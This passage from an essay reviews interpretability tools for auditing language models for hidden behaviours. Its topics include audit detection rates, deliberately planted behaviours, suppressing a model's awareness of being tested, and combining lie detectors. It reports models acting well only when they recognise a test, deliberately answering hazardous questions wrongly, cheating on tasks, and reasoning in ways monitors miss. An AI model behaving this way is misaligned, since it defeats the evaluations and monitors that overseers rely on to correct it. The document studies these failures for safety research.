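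Steering towards honesty failed for a different reason. The steered models often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent investigated these false confessions. Like patching along a route the model doesn't normally use, steering changed the output without revealing what the model does on its own.

*AuditBench* also gives a rough idea of how little a clean audit proves. If a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden behaviour, a clean result from an audit that detects 58% of such behaviours lowers that chance to 4.5%. On the hardest models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, so a clean result would lower the chance only to 8%. Both success rates overstate how well an auditor would do in a real case, where it would also have to work out which of its ten guesses was right. And because every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, the success rates don't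 show how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

Finding a behaviour doesn't necessarily reveal a goal, either. A model that always flatters people may have no aim in doing so, just as the loan model may have had no plan to deceive its monitor.

### Does access to the activations add anything?

A tool that reads activations can seem to help when the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled for this by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model followed a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false rule. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict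 the model's other decisions.

When the models explained their behavior truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool for examining their internals. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based methods improved the agent's accuracy by three to five percentage points. SAEs, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations directly into words, gave no reliable benefit.

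A gradient measures how much the decision would change if the input changed slightly, so it is closer to a small intervention than to a recording. This may be why it did best. Zhong and colleagues found that gradients mostly tracked which facts affected the decision, while the other readings mostly reflected which facts were present and what their values were. Brain scans taken during a task have much the same problem as those other readings.

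The paper also proves a limit on how much a tool can add. Let $D$ be the questions and answers the auditor has seen, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's decision on it. The best achievable accuracy rises by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ is the information that the tool gives about the decision beyond everything else the auditor has. If the tool only repeats what the model has already explained, $I$ is zero and so is the gain. Gao's proof about ideal observers doesn't rule out a gain here, because this auditor has only ten examples to go on.

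The way researchers plant a behaviour can also distort these comparisons. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that Pando's models had become worse at ordinary conversation and that their written reasoning no longer resembled the original model's. When they retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on those that had recovered the most general knowledge and conversational ability. Some of the negative results may therefore come from studying damaged models.

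Planting a behaviour can also make tools that read a model's internals look better than they are. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that narrow training changes a small, readable part of the activations. A goal that developed gradually over ordinary training might be more spread out and harder to detect. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool's benefit on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

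A newer tool has done better than those in *AuditBench*, though on a narrower test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description. On an automated audit of a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool beat the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. But the training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, whether or not they are true. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* recommends using the descriptions to generate hypotheses that auditors then check independently.

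### Suppressing a model's awareness of tests

A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed essentially no misaligned behaviour in some of Anthropic's tests because it recognised them, as Nanda recounts in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic's researchers found that the model's activations contained representations of being tested, and they suppressed those representations. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time, according to *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, which describes this as using interpretability to fix a broken evaluation.

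The reading suggested why the model was behaving well, and the intervention tested that explanation through its effect on behaviour. The result is specific to test awareness only if pushing the activations just as hard in unrelated directions has a smaller effect. The 8% rate also may not match how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. Suppressing its sense of being tested can produce activations that no real conversation would, so the model may behave differently than it would if it believed it was talking to a customer.

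An experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the same steps. The model often chose wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the correct ones might help someone do harm, answering only 48.1% correctly. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that steering a single feature associated with refusal restored most of the correct answers. The result is preliminary, but it identifies a feature that affects these wrong answers, which a lie detector wouldn't do.

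Anthropic has continued this work in 2026. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used the natural-language tool to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, then confirmed them with independent methods. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* (Yalvaçer) describes how Anthropic read unspoken test awareness from Claude Mythos Preview's activations, then suppressed it to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

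Some of the findings in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, come only from reading a model's internal representations. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out. This makes it less likely that the model acts out of ignorance. But an auditor would have to change the representation of transgression to learn whether that representation restrains the model, encourages it or has no effect.

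The most recent card leaves a similar question open. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's readings of model internals linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. An AI judge scored each transcript after an investigator had examined it with interpretability tools. cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the model would have behaved worse in the 43% of transcripts if it had not suspected a test.

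Someone outside the company can measure part of this effect by changing the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, a closely related model, a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it directly shows a change in behaviour and doesn't require access to the model's activations.

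An auditor can easily tell a model in a prompt that it is being tested, but an assurance that it isn't may not work if the model already represents the situation as a test. Suppressing that representation doesn't depend on the assurance working, so questioning can't easily replace internal access here.

### Reliable proof or one layer among several

Even good tools may not be reliable enough to rule out deception in a model. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) doesn't expect current research, in interpretability or elsewhere, to produce highly reliable ways to check whether superintelligent systems are safe. Nanda argues that interpretability readings contain errors, that researchers have no known answers to compare them with, and that the absence of deception is very hard to prove. Questioning a model is also unreliable, because a sufficiently intelligent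 system can get around it. Nanda therefore recommends combining several methods, with interpretability as one layer of defence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda praises probes as a boring technique that works.

Recent events support the caution about proving absence. In September 2026, in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

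A second detection method helps more if it misses different cases from the first. If a probe and a language model that reads the transcript each miss half of all lies, together they miss a quarter when their errors are independent and half when they miss the same lies. Al Zami and colleagues describe results that suggest the errors differ. On Liars' Bench, a language model reading the transcript is the best detector overall, but it can't detect false denials of knowledge, which the knowledge direction detects with some success. On models that Cooney and colleagues trained to deny beliefs they really held, detectors based on activations did much worse than before, while a reader of the models' written reasoning remained accurate. Treating an output as a lie whenever either method flags it catches more lies, but it also includes both methods' false alarms. Readings can become less accurate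 when developers train a model against them, so a method that works now may need retesting after every change in training.

Written reasoning may also become less useful for auditing. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to aim mainly for a complete account of how models work, now gives more of its effort to catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding out what caused it.
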